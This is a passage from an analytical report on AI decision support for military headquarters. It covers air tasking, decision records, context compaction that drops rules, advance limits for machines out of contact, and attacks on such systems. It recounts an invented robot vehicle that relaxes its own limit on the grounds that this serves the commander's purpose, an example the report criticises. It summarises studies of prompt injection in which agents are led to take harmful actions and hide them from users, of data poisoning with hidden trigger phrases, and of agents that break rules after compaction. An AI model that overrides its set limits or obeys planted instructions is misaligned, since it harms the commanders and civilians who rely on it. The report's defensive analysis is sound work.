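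These results suggest two designs. A planning staff with several hours can use a system that generates and ranks many options. At 10:00, a commander who looks at the 60 vehicles and thinks "river crossing" needs help checking that thought. The system could list what normally accompanies a crossing, such as bridging equipment, engineers at the bank and artillery moving forward, and show which of these the sensors have found. It should also show where nobody has looked.

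However, commanders of large forces have a weaker basis for recognizing situations than fire officers do. A city fire officer may have seen hundreds of house fires, while a division commander may never have fought at a defended river. Unlike a fire, an enemy can also deliberately imitate a familiar pattern. When the evidence does not fit a familiar pattern, or the commander has no relevant experience, a short list of different options becomes useful again. A system that supports recognition can also offer this list, provided the list appears only after the commander has had a chance to examine the situation.

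### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Some military decisions are slow because of the staff work behind them. In their CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined one example, the joint air tasking cycle, in which American planners turn a commander's guidance into a day of flights. The standard cycle takes 72 hours.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Main product | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
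| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive for air operations | Not part of the case study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A prioritised target list | Keep one current set of target data in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Weapons and aircraft for each target | Gather data on what is available, while experienced planners choose |
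| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weaponeering | A master attack plan, due at 24 hours | Produce a schedule in minutes for people to review |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and supporting instructions | Draft the documents for people to review |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | The flights | Not part of the case study |
| Assessment | During and after the flights | Reports on damage and results | Speed up the processing of reports |

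Even when the system works perfectly, three or four days pass between the guidance and the strike. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one of the two authors saw this often frustrate General Tommy Franks, who wanted to move known targets up the list. A few aircraft wait on alert for urgent targets, but they cannot strike dozens. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, and planners struggle to fit in dozens of changes after that.

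Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to save the most time in target development, allocation and order production. Allocation now seems to take 12 to 18 hours, judging by a 2005 Air Force thesis, and they think it might take only a few hours with AI, including review. Producing the order would take only as long as people need to check and approve it. They do not expect AI to match weapons to targets reliably.

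According to the study's summary, AI would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but that figure counts the overlap between stages twice. The steps run from 60 to 12 hours before the first flights, a span of 48 hours. Shortening the allocation stage will not bring the flights forward by the same amount if planners are still waiting for the target list. The proposal also would not shorten the 12 hours for guidance or the 12 hours between the order and the first flights. All the savings are estimates, since nobody has yet built the complete system.

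As with ammunition supply, the main obstacle is getting access to data about a force's own people and equipment. In one example from the study, a target requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. The software cannot assign the mission without data on whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile. The squadron has this information, but may treat it as an administrative record. Somebody then has to call the squadron, which delays a schedule that took only minutes to calculate.

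Some of the people who hold such data have sensible reasons for not sharing it, since others may misunderstand it or use it without knowing its limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want these owners to help decide how the software uses their data. Orders from above to share data have had mixed results. Over two decades of official encouragement, American forces greatly improved the sharing of intelligence and unit locations, but made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, drivers and pilots' qualifications. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to list its data and how to access it.

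### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The best-known figure for AI's effect on staff work comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

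The corps developed its system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who could hide and shoot back. The two staff counts may also cover different groups. The 20 people are only the members of the cell and do not include the engineers at 21 or more companies who built and adjusted the software. The 2,000 people who helped the earlier cell could include many who worked outside it.

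Probasco gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour, errors or time from detection to firing. She relied mainly on interviews and also visited a development exercise in June 2023. Later accounts disagree about the date of the achievement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022, while CSIS links it to the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

A large saving in labour is still plausible. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that before such systems people spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it, so software that brings the data together could remove most of the work. The comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from AI, because satellites, networks and ordinary software also improved over those two decades. It also cannot show that the 20 people chose better targets, harmed fewer civilians or would do as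 well under attack.

### When faster drafting only moves the queue

A smaller staff does not necessarily make a headquarters faster. Suppose a staff takes 20 minutes to draft an order, and coordination and approval take another 60. If software cuts drafting to 1 minute, drafting becomes 20 times faster, but the whole cycle falls only from 80 minutes to 61, or by about 24 per cent. Instant drafting would save just one more minute.

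Faster drafting can also create new delays. Suppose the commander needs 15 minutes to judge each proposal and so can handle four an hour. If the staff drafts three an hour, the commander can keep up. With the new software, the staff sends six an hour. The backlog then grows by two an hour, so 12 proposals are waiting after a six-hour shift, and the commander needs three hours to clear them. By then, the situation described in the last ones may have changed.

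The easiest way to shorten that queue is to spend less time on each decision. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will help units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds per decision. If 20 people split the decisions equally and each worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is hardly enough to check a doubtful image.

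Speed does help where drafting causes the delay, as it seems to in air allocation, or where the enemy sets the deadline. At the river, cutting the time for orders from 20 minutes to 1 would give the commander 59 minutes to confirm and decide, up from 40.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who checks and how people oversee the work. A headquarters could combine proposals that concern the same choice, hold routine ones until the next decision point, or delegate more of them to subordinates, in keeping with the existing doctrine of mission command. For example, a brigade commander could reroute a supply convoy without asking the division, as long as the new route stays within limits the division commander set in advance.

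## Recording earlier decisions and using them as limits

The commander's 06:00 order to keep the South bridge intact informs and limits decisions for the rest of the day. Anyone planning a move near the river knows that the division intends to use the bridge. Nobody below the commander may demolish it, and no software may send an order to do so.

Software has to treat information and limits differently. Officers can weigh a piece of information against newer reports and set it aside, but only someone with the right authority can set aside a limit. A system that stores the 06:00 order only as information may mention the bridge in its summary but still recommend destroying it. If the system treated everything the commander had said as a limit, the staff would struggle to carry out even routine movements.

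### What a decision record contains

A decision record stores a decision in a form that both officers and software can read. Seven fields are enough to record the 06:00 order.

| Field | Entry for the 06:00 decision | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the South bridge intact | Software treats the bridge as free to destroy |
| Reason | The division will counterattack across it at 18:00 | Units go on guarding the bridge after the counterattack is off |
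| Assumptions | The bridge can carry tanks, and the enemy's main crossing will not come at North before 18:00 | Nobody notices when events undermine the plan |
| Authority | The division commander, or the deputy if the commander is out of contact | A duty officer reverses the order, or everyone waits because nobody knows whom to ask |
| Expiry | 22:00, when the last unit should be across | Old orders pile up and block new plans |
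| What reopens it | Enemy bridging vehicles pass the road junction, the bridge suffers damage, or higher headquarters cancels the counterattack | The order stays in force in conditions the commander never had in mind |
| What depends on it | The reserve brigade's counterattack, for which it must assemble near South by 15:00, and an ammunition convoy that crosses at 20:00 | The staff reverses the order and forgets the convoy |

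Knowing the reason for an order lets subordinates use their initiative. A battalion commander who knows about the counterattack will also keep the approach road clear, even though that wasn't in the order. An order that expires without warning at 22:00 is dangerous if the counterattack is running late, so the system should ask the commander shortly before then to renew or close the record.

Somebody has to fill in these fields, and the observations from the National Training Center showed that units under pressure already neglect simpler tools. A language model could draft the record from the written order, and an officer could correct it. The staff can also save effort by recording only decisions that bind somebody else.

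### Checking a proposal against the record

The system can run the same check on every proposal before anyone sees it. It first finds every active record that shares a place, unit, supply or time with the proposal. It then tests whether the proposal would undo a recorded decision or take away something that decision needs. Next, it looks for reports that contradict an assumption behind the decision or meet a condition for reopening it. If it finds a conflict, it sends the proposal to the person with authority over the earlier decision.

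Ordinary software can do most of this work without a language model. It can compare the name of a bridge, the location of a brigade and two times, and it will give the same answer every time. A language model may catch conflicts that appear only in the text, such as a plan to park fuel trucks on the approach road. It will also miss some conflicts and raise false alarms, so its findings should supplement the fixed checks, not replace them.

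At 10:00 the system proposes sending the reserve north and demolishing the bridge. Without the record of earlier decisions, this looks reasonable, because the system's data show only an idle reserve and an undefended crossing.

With the record, the system reports that either move would make the 06:00 decision impossible to carry out. Demolition would destroy the bridge that the counterattack needs, and moving the reserve would take away the force that would cross it. If the commander approved the move at 10:10, the orders would go out by 10:30 and the brigade would reach North at 12:30. It would have to leave at 13:00 to assemble near South by 15:00, so it would spend four hours on the road for half an hour at North. The system adds that no sensor has reported bridging vehicles at the junction, gives the time a drone last observed the junction, and names the division commander as the person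 who can reverse the decision.

The commander may still reverse the decision to save the bridge for a counterattack. If the 60 vehicles are the main attack, keeping to that decision could lose the battle. But because the decision is recorded, the commander can see that accepting the plan for North would mean giving up the counterattack. People who see an earlier decision on the screen may cling to it. Showing its assumptions and the conditions for reopening it alongside the decision gives them a reason to reconsider it.

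### Handovers, other headquarters and replaced orders

At each shift handover, the system can list the active records, starting with those that rest on a shaky assumption or expire during the coming shift, so that a deputy doesn't come on duty unaware of the counterattack. The outgoing officer then needs to explain only what the records leave out. The incoming officer should also check that the records are still valid. AI agents can fail to make this check too. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines agents that inherit a constraint from an earlier memory and do not check whether something has replaced it.

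Decisions at other headquarters can also bind the division. The corps above it may have promised the South bridge to a neighbouring division for the next day. Armies already have a category for such cases, the reserved demolition, which only a named level of command may order. The division's software can apply that limit only if the corps shares it. If the reason is secret, the corps can share only the limit and the name of the person to ask. The division then can't tell when the reason no longer applies, so it has to ask more often.

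Later orders also replace earlier ones, often only in part. If at 11:00 the commander postpones the counterattack to 20:00, the assembly time moves to 17:00 and the expiry to midnight, but the order about the bridge stands. The new record should list exactly which fields it replaces, so that the software doesn't delete the bridge order with the rest of the 06:00 order or keep two times for one attack. The new times affect the next proposal, because a reserve that set off after the 11:00 change could spend an hour and 40 minutes at North and still return in time.

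Language models handle such changes unreliably. *FlowState* (2026) summarises a test called STALE, in which agents sometimes failed to recognise that an old memory was no longer valid even though the update was available. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI's own test of updating outdated information showed 75.1 per cent success, up from 9.4 per cent, but a headquarters can't accept one failure in four when the information is an order. Software may also recall the new order but keep acting on the old one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) therefore judges an agent by the state in which it leaves a simulated world, and its harder tasks test whether the agent acts on the latest value.

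### Choices that engineers made before the battle

Some of the decisions that shape the 10:00 proposal date from months or years earlier, when engineers chose the training data, the number of options on the screen and the confidence at which the software counts a shape as a military vehicle. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats such choices as part of human control, alongside the later decisions of commanders and operators. It argues that if lawyers are absent at this stage, technical choices in effect settle questions of legal compliance.

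An engineer can greatly change what a detector reports by setting its confidence threshold. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. With a low threshold, it might find 95 of the military vehicles but also label 90 civilian ones as military. Raising the threshold might reduce the mislabeled civilian vehicles to 9 but cause the detector to miss 30 military ones. The count of 60 vehicles near North depends partly on this setting, which the commander has probably never seen.

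Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability should determine the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians. A developer who sets a detector's threshold to get a good test score chooses that balance without using any of the three. Design choices should therefore be recorded in the same way as the commander's decisions. The detector's record could state who approved the threshold, that the tests assumed clear weather and European roads, and that the threshold should be reconsidered if there is fog or a software update. The system could then warn the division when fog reaches the river.

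### What language models remember over a long operation

A language model answers from its training and from the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When an operation produces more text than the window holds, some of it must be left out, and that may include the 06:00 order.

The US Army War College ran into this problem in late May 2025, when officers used Scale AI's Donovan system in a week-long secret-level war game. The college's *Issue Papers* describe the game as the first classified one to focus on war plans at the level of a theatre army, the army headquarters for a whole region. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan could not recall earlier rounds of work "without directed management", which presumably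 means that users had to bring the material back themselves. Donovan also guessed at movement times that it should have calculated. The programme that paid for the licences could not fund repairs, and the system did not improve.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, conclude more broadly that language models lacked reliable long-term memory beyond their context windows. They say Donovan used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a separate game in July 2025. The May game probably used it too, but neither article confirms this. The finding comes from one product in one exercise, and neither article gives a score for memory, so it is better evidence that the fault exists than of how often it occurs.

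Context windows have grown since then, and a short exercise fits easily. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an agent at the US Army's staff college whose 128,000-token window held the whole scenario and the relevant doctrine. Some newer models can take in a million tokens, but long tasks still exceed that. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that used an average of 8 million tokens per problem.

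The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction with several models on long programming and research tasks. For two models with million-token windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores barely changed when the software compacted earlier and more often. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark under the most frequent compaction.

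Summarizing harmed the rules more than the scores. One benchmark gives the agent three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the three on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

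The order to keep the South bridge intact is at risk of being lost this way, because it is an instruction about what to leave alone. A staff that judged the software by the quality of its plans might not notice that the order was gone. The tests used programming tasks, not staff work, and newer models may do better, but the mechanism would be the same in a headquarters.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after it disappears from their context. Seven models each received a rule, worked for a while and then got a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while it was in their context. After compaction replaced the earlier context with a summary, they broke it in 30 per cent of cases, and the two worst models did so in 59 per cent. They never broke it when the summary included the rule. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15,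 the share of rules that were kept fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

Violations also rose more for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit (50 percentage points), than for general safety norms that the models had learned in training (6 points). The 06:00 order is like the spending limit, because a model could not have learned in training that this bridge must stand today.

To fix this, Chen stored the rule outside the conversation and put it back after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, although Chen reports that simple versions of the method still fail under harder tests. Software can handle a decision record the same way, keeping it in a database and giving the model the relevant entries each time it requests a plan. The entries must come from the current version of the record, or the software will keep giving the model an order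 that the commander has replaced.

Saving everything is a weaker solution. Salle and colleagues also tried writing the full history to a file that the agent could consult, and this did not improve task scores. *Designing AI Integration*, by Noll and McConnell, describes a US Army planning group that had its AI keep a running scratch pad to avoid losing context between exercise events. This takes little effort and is probably useful, but if the AI decides what to write down, it may leave out the same orders that a summary would.

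An agent that loses its memory can waste effort as well as break orders. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a fault left agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average number of turns per task rose from 22 to 30. A headquarters system with the same fault might send a drone to search a road that another drone had just searched.

### Limits for when nobody can answer

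A conflict report is useful only if someone can respond to it. Boardman and McNeish list several situations in which live supervision may be impossible: the enemy or the weather cuts communications, the response is needed too quickly, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex for a person to process. In these situations, the commander has to set limits beforehand on where, when and how a system may act, and state what should make it stop.

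At the river, the commander might expect radio jamming near North and authorise armed drones to hunt for bridging vehicles. The drones may attack only that type of vehicle, only inside a marked area on the enemy bank, and only between 10:30 and noon. They must break off if they lose track of their position or detect buses or people on foot near the target. An officer who spots buses in a later image can't reach the drones, so the legal duty to cancel an attack has to be met partly through these abort conditions.

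Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A clock can enforce the time limit, and a position receiver can enforce the area limit unless the enemy interferes with it. The limit on targets depends on a classifier, which may mistake a crane lorry for a bridging vehicle. A small area and a short period reduce the harm from such a mistake, as well as the chance that refugees arrive after the commander has decided.

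Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such limits in an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before an operation, the commander would work through simulated situations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down simulations of very fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols. The commander would then sign the directive, authorising certain actions under certain conditions.

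Devitt suggests that the directive cover nine things: the system's capabilities, the conditions it needs, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records that the system must keep. Most of this overlaps with a decision record, but the list has no separate entry for an expiry time or for events that reopen the decision. A directive for a machine out of contact needs both, since nobody can tell the machine that its orders are out of date.

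The medical comparison also shows how directives fail. A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient was poorly informed, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders, arguing that one who signs after a partial briefing has not really decided. The more serious problem, for which she cites a large body of evidence, is that advance care directives often do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't foresee the choices they will face. She answers that machines can be restricted to a few functions and will keep following the directive. The restriction helps, but a machine that keeps following a directive after the situation has changed makes the problem worse.

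Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) also use the main title *Meaningful Human Command*, but they propose treating the machine more like a subordinate under mission command, free to adapt its method when conditions change.

One fictional example of this is a robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must send back a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust on the track forces it to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted the soldier saved, and the commander approves once contact returns.

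The vehicle's choice looks sensible, but the story and its ending are invented. The commander had not said what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle relaxed its own limit on the grounds that this served the commander's purpose. Software at the river could likewise conclude that the commander wants above all to save the division, and demolish the South bridge. The commander in the story could have avoided the problem by adding an instruction to accept a detour of up to 10 per cent if there was no reply within two minutes and the soldier was stable. Commanders should also mark the limits that a machine may never relax, whatever it concludes about their purpose, including limits on irreversible acts such as destroying a bridge.

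### Building intent into algorithms

Both proposals require someone to turn a commander's intent into a form that software can use. One method is to give each aim a weight. Suppose planning software takes 25 points off any plan that destroys the South bridge, but adds 30 because demolition would protect the division's flank. Destroying the bridge then scores 5 points higher than leaving it intact. Raising the penalty to 40 would reverse that result, but demolition would still score higher in a situation where its benefit was worth 50.

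A fixed constraint protects the bridge better than a weight does, because the software discards every plan that would destroy it. But the commander never sees those plans, and might want one if enemy tanks were about to cross. The software should therefore show how many plans it excluded and which decision record excluded them. Constraints suit orders that only a person may reverse. For aims that a commander is willing to trade against each other, such as speed and fuel, weights work better.

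In May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. They object to human approval as the final step, because by then the algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few options. They would build intent into the software from the start and have it shape every step.

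Their scheme sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes, which they call its frequency, f. Slow components include the commander's intent and policy, and fast ones include reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) scales the system's own activity A(f) to produce its actual behaviour S(f). For example, a weight of 0.2 on fast reactions would cut their influence to a fifth. Such a low weight could stop a system from abandoning its mission whenever a sensor reports something new.

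The scheme suits behaviour that varies by degrees, but it suits the bridge less well because demolition happens once and even a small tendency towards it could be enough to cause it. The article reports no test and does not explain how to turn a sentence such as "keep the South bridge for the counterattack" into a weight. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap and suggest an ontology, a formal vocabulary of roles, tasks and constraints that people and machines share. Until such methods have worked in tests, a short list of explicit constraints is easier for a commander to check than a set of weights.

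### The dispute over live override

Critics of advance limits argue that nobody can foresee every case. Just Security accepts that no testing programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Detailed plans for people have the same weakness. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. This suggests that a person should be able to step in at the last moment.

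Santoro replies that this is the least reliable safeguard in combat, because the person at the screen is tired, under stress and short of time. His example is a white van in an area where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. An operator has to judge it by its movements, its timing and the places it passes. He argues that engineers can build those clues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person. If the situation is too new for a model trained on a great deal of data, he sees no reason to expect one person under pressure to do better. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong and leave individual decisions to rules people set in advance.

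Santoro is right about speed, since an operator with three seconds can do little except agree. Just Security adds that operators may have less control than the developers and commanders who acted before them. Santoro's argument is weaker where people have time and a separate source of information, because he assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. The deputy at the river can radio a battalion and ask what the 60 vehicles look like. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house had noticed a strange quiet that a model might never have received as data. Santoro also offers no measurements of how often people and models fail in unfamiliar situations, so his claim that people would do no better is a conjecture.

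The choice between advance limits and live override therefore depends on the decision. Defence against incoming missiles has to rely mostly on advance limits. When the decision is whether to move a reserve brigade, an officer has time to ask questions and should keep the power to refuse. Stopping a machine is usually safer than letting a doubtful action go ahead, but it can be more dangerous, as when it strands a vehicle with a wounded soldier inside.

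At the South bridge, the commander can use both. While the radio works, only the commander may order the demolition. If the engineers at the bridge lose contact and enemy tanks are driving onto it, the engineers' officer may blow it up. This rule works without anyone having to foresee how the tanks got there.

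## Showing enemy action, including attacks on the system itself

The engineers at the South bridge can see whether the tanks driving onto it are real, but the division commander sees only symbols on a screen. The enemy can interfere at every step between a vehicle and its symbol.

At North, a radar and a camera pick up the 60 vehicles. A classifier labels them, a radio link carries the labels to headquarters, a database merges them with other reports, and a language model writes the sentence the commander reads. Nathaniel Bastian manages an AI security programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complains that people who assess such systems have concentrated on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data pipeline, the links and the system's surroundings.

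### Hiding and decoys

An enemy can fool an AI system without hacking it. A CIA article distinguishes denial, which stops the other side from collecting information, from deception, which feeds it false, misleading or "true but tailored" information. An enemy attacking at South would want to do both, by camouflaging the real force and placing decoys at North.

Ukrainian crews protect their Patriot air defence systems with replicas made of wood, metal and salvaged parts. Two US Army officers found that Russian forces can sometimes recognise a decoy on closer inspection (report summarised in Stars and Stripes, 2026). By then the decoy has delayed their targeting and given the real unit time to fire or move. After a strike on a decoy, the crews rearrange other equipment nearby so that the attack seems to have succeeded. Russian forces have posted videos celebrating the destruction of Patriots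 that turned out to be fakes.

Decoys can also expose the side that shoots at them. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which the Blue force used AI-assisted targeting to shell what looked like Red's artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and Red had also imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's firing revealed its positions, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Because this was an exercise and the explanation came from the winning commander, the account is better evidence of how the trick works than of how often it would succeed.

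The commander at the river would see 60 vehicle symbols, perhaps with high confidence scores, because a good decoy looks like the vehicles in the classifier's training images. The system could warn the commander when sensors give conflicting readings, for instance when the camera shows tanks but a heat sensor finds no warm engines. This would make deception harder but not impossible, because Chinese doctrine includes copying a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals and its engine vibration, and one Chinese company sells inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Neither article measures how often a second type of sensor exposes a decoy.

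### Jamming and false signals

Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, while spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American special forces and Kurdish fighters used false signals and communications to suggest a large attack from the north. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics*, the deception kept significant Iraqi forces in the north while the main offensive came from the south and west. False signals could likewise lead the commander at the river to hold the reserve brigade in the wrong place.

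Jamming can make a dangerous area look calm. If the enemy jams the radar covering South and the screen keeps showing its last picture, the commander still sees an empty riverbank. Spoofing can add vehicles that don't exist or put a friendly unit in the wrong place. The system could warn that a sensor has stopped reporting, that the noise around it has risen, or that a unit appears to have moved faster than its vehicles can drive.

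False signals can also distort a system's baseline for normal activity. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes software that groups ordinary flights and flags the one that does not fit, such as a long-range patrol. If deception prevents the software from grouping the flights accurately, it may not flag the unusual one. According to the article, such failures can make a commander distrust the system's recommendations in general.

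An enemy may also send more signals than the system can process. Defense One reports that Chinese planners treat computing power as a target, alongside data and algorithms, and would flood the area with electromagnetic noise to tie it up. The Atlantic Council warns that noisy data can add to the fog of war for commanders who use decision support. A system could prioritize reports relevant to the commander's critical information requirements and show how many reports are waiting. Defense One gives no figures for how well any defence against jamming or false signals works.

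### Planted reports in open sources

Decision support systems may also draw on public information, including social media posts, which anyone can write. IAPS gives the example of a system that combines intercepted messages and satellite images with posts from civilians who have noticed military movements.

The system should assess whether an image is artificial separately from whether the event it shows happened. During the 2026 war with Iran, a video of an inflatable Iranian tank spread widely online, alongside claims that Iran had 900,000 of them. The National (2026) called the video a fairly obvious AI fake. An AI-made picture showed damage to a US naval base in Bahrain, and an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes said it turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". A perfect detector of AI images would have flagged both, and an analyst who then discarded both would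 have lost a correct report.

The commander at the river might see five public reports of tanks near North that seem to confirm the radar. The system could warn that all five copy one video, that the video first appeared the day before, or that nobody has matched its background to the riverbank. The National reports no test of such warnings.

### Tampering with training data and models

An enemy can also act long before the battle by planting documents where developers will collect them to train a model. This is called data poisoning. INSS, an Israeli security institute, points out that users may never see the planted documents, only their effects.

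In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker must plant in the training data to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

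The poisoned models behaved normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests can miss the fault. A commander would notice gibberish, but the attack also worked with subtler effects. In other experiments, Souly and colleagues made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. None of these experiments involved a military task, and the largest models now in use have far more than 13 billion parameters.

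Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German trigger. The speed varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned text, but they had too few cases to explain why. IAPS warns that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including attacks by friendly testers. INSS (2026) groups the defences into cleaning the data before training, making the training more resistant, and repairing the model afterwards. An army that buys a finished commercial model has to rely on the supplier for the first two.

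The commander would see a fluent, ordinary summary that is wrong in one respect. The model is unlikely to warn of the error, so the warning has to come from something that doesn't share its training data. For example, ordinary software could count the vehicles in the database and flag a summary that gives a different number. A second language model is a weaker check, because its developer may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

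### Malicious instructions in documents

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence in the same form, as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. At a headquarters, the document could be a captured file, a web page or an email from a local official. Developers often put labels and warnings around untrusted text. These help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that they do not create a hard security boundary.

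*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, the attacker had to get an agent that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A commander relying on that agent would see a normal-looking summary with one item missing.

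The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent against the least resistant, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The attackers knew what the agent was doing and which action they had to cause, which an enemy often would not know. However, they had only one turn to influence the agent, whereas an enemy might have weeks.

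Newer models resist these attacks better. Anthropic reports that, in a later test using attacks from such competitions, an attacker had a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding against its Claude Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, compared with 9.2 per cent for the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 per cent for most others. The results depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a figure of 2.0 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, but this rose to 4.8 per cent after the testers added new scenarios and attacks.

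Even a very low success rate leaves a risk when the enemy can keep trying. In the test of Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 attempts succeeded, or about 0.07 per cent. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an enemy who planted 1,000 documents would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Planting more documents would also make it more likely that somebody noticed.

Anthropic therefore adds two checks. One looks for hidden instructions in incoming material, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. A headquarters could go further and prevent the model that reads outside documents from sending orders or changing decision records. If the first check finds something, the system could show an officer the suspicious passage and its source, and withhold the file from the model until the officer has read it.

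### What military red teams have tested

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses before the enemy does. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen argue that AI red-teaming should build on the older practice of cyber red-teaming, with realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement. They also warn that engineers often cannot patch a flaw in an AI system. When a red team finds a flaw that engineers cannot patch, the army may have to restrict what the system does.

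Bastian's DARPA programme, SABER, is the main American attempt to do this on the battlefield. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in controlled conditions, and the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER will spend about two years building a red team and trying out its methods. After four months of planning, the team is to spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles, and then repeat the exercise with drones.

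DARPA's guidance for SABER bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much an attacker's inside knowledge matters. Contractors have begun work, including BAE Systems, which has a $3.9 million contract, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). The public descriptions of SABER contain plans but no results. Its targets are vehicles, so a good result would not show how well a headquarters system resists the same enemy.

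Bastian told DARPA that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm on the battlefield. At the river, decoys at North, jamming at South and planted videos of tanks would all support the same false picture. A staff that checked each one separately might take their agreement as confirmation.

### What the report of 60 vehicles is worth

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a report should change a belief, based on how probable the report would be under each explanation and how probable each explanation was beforehand.

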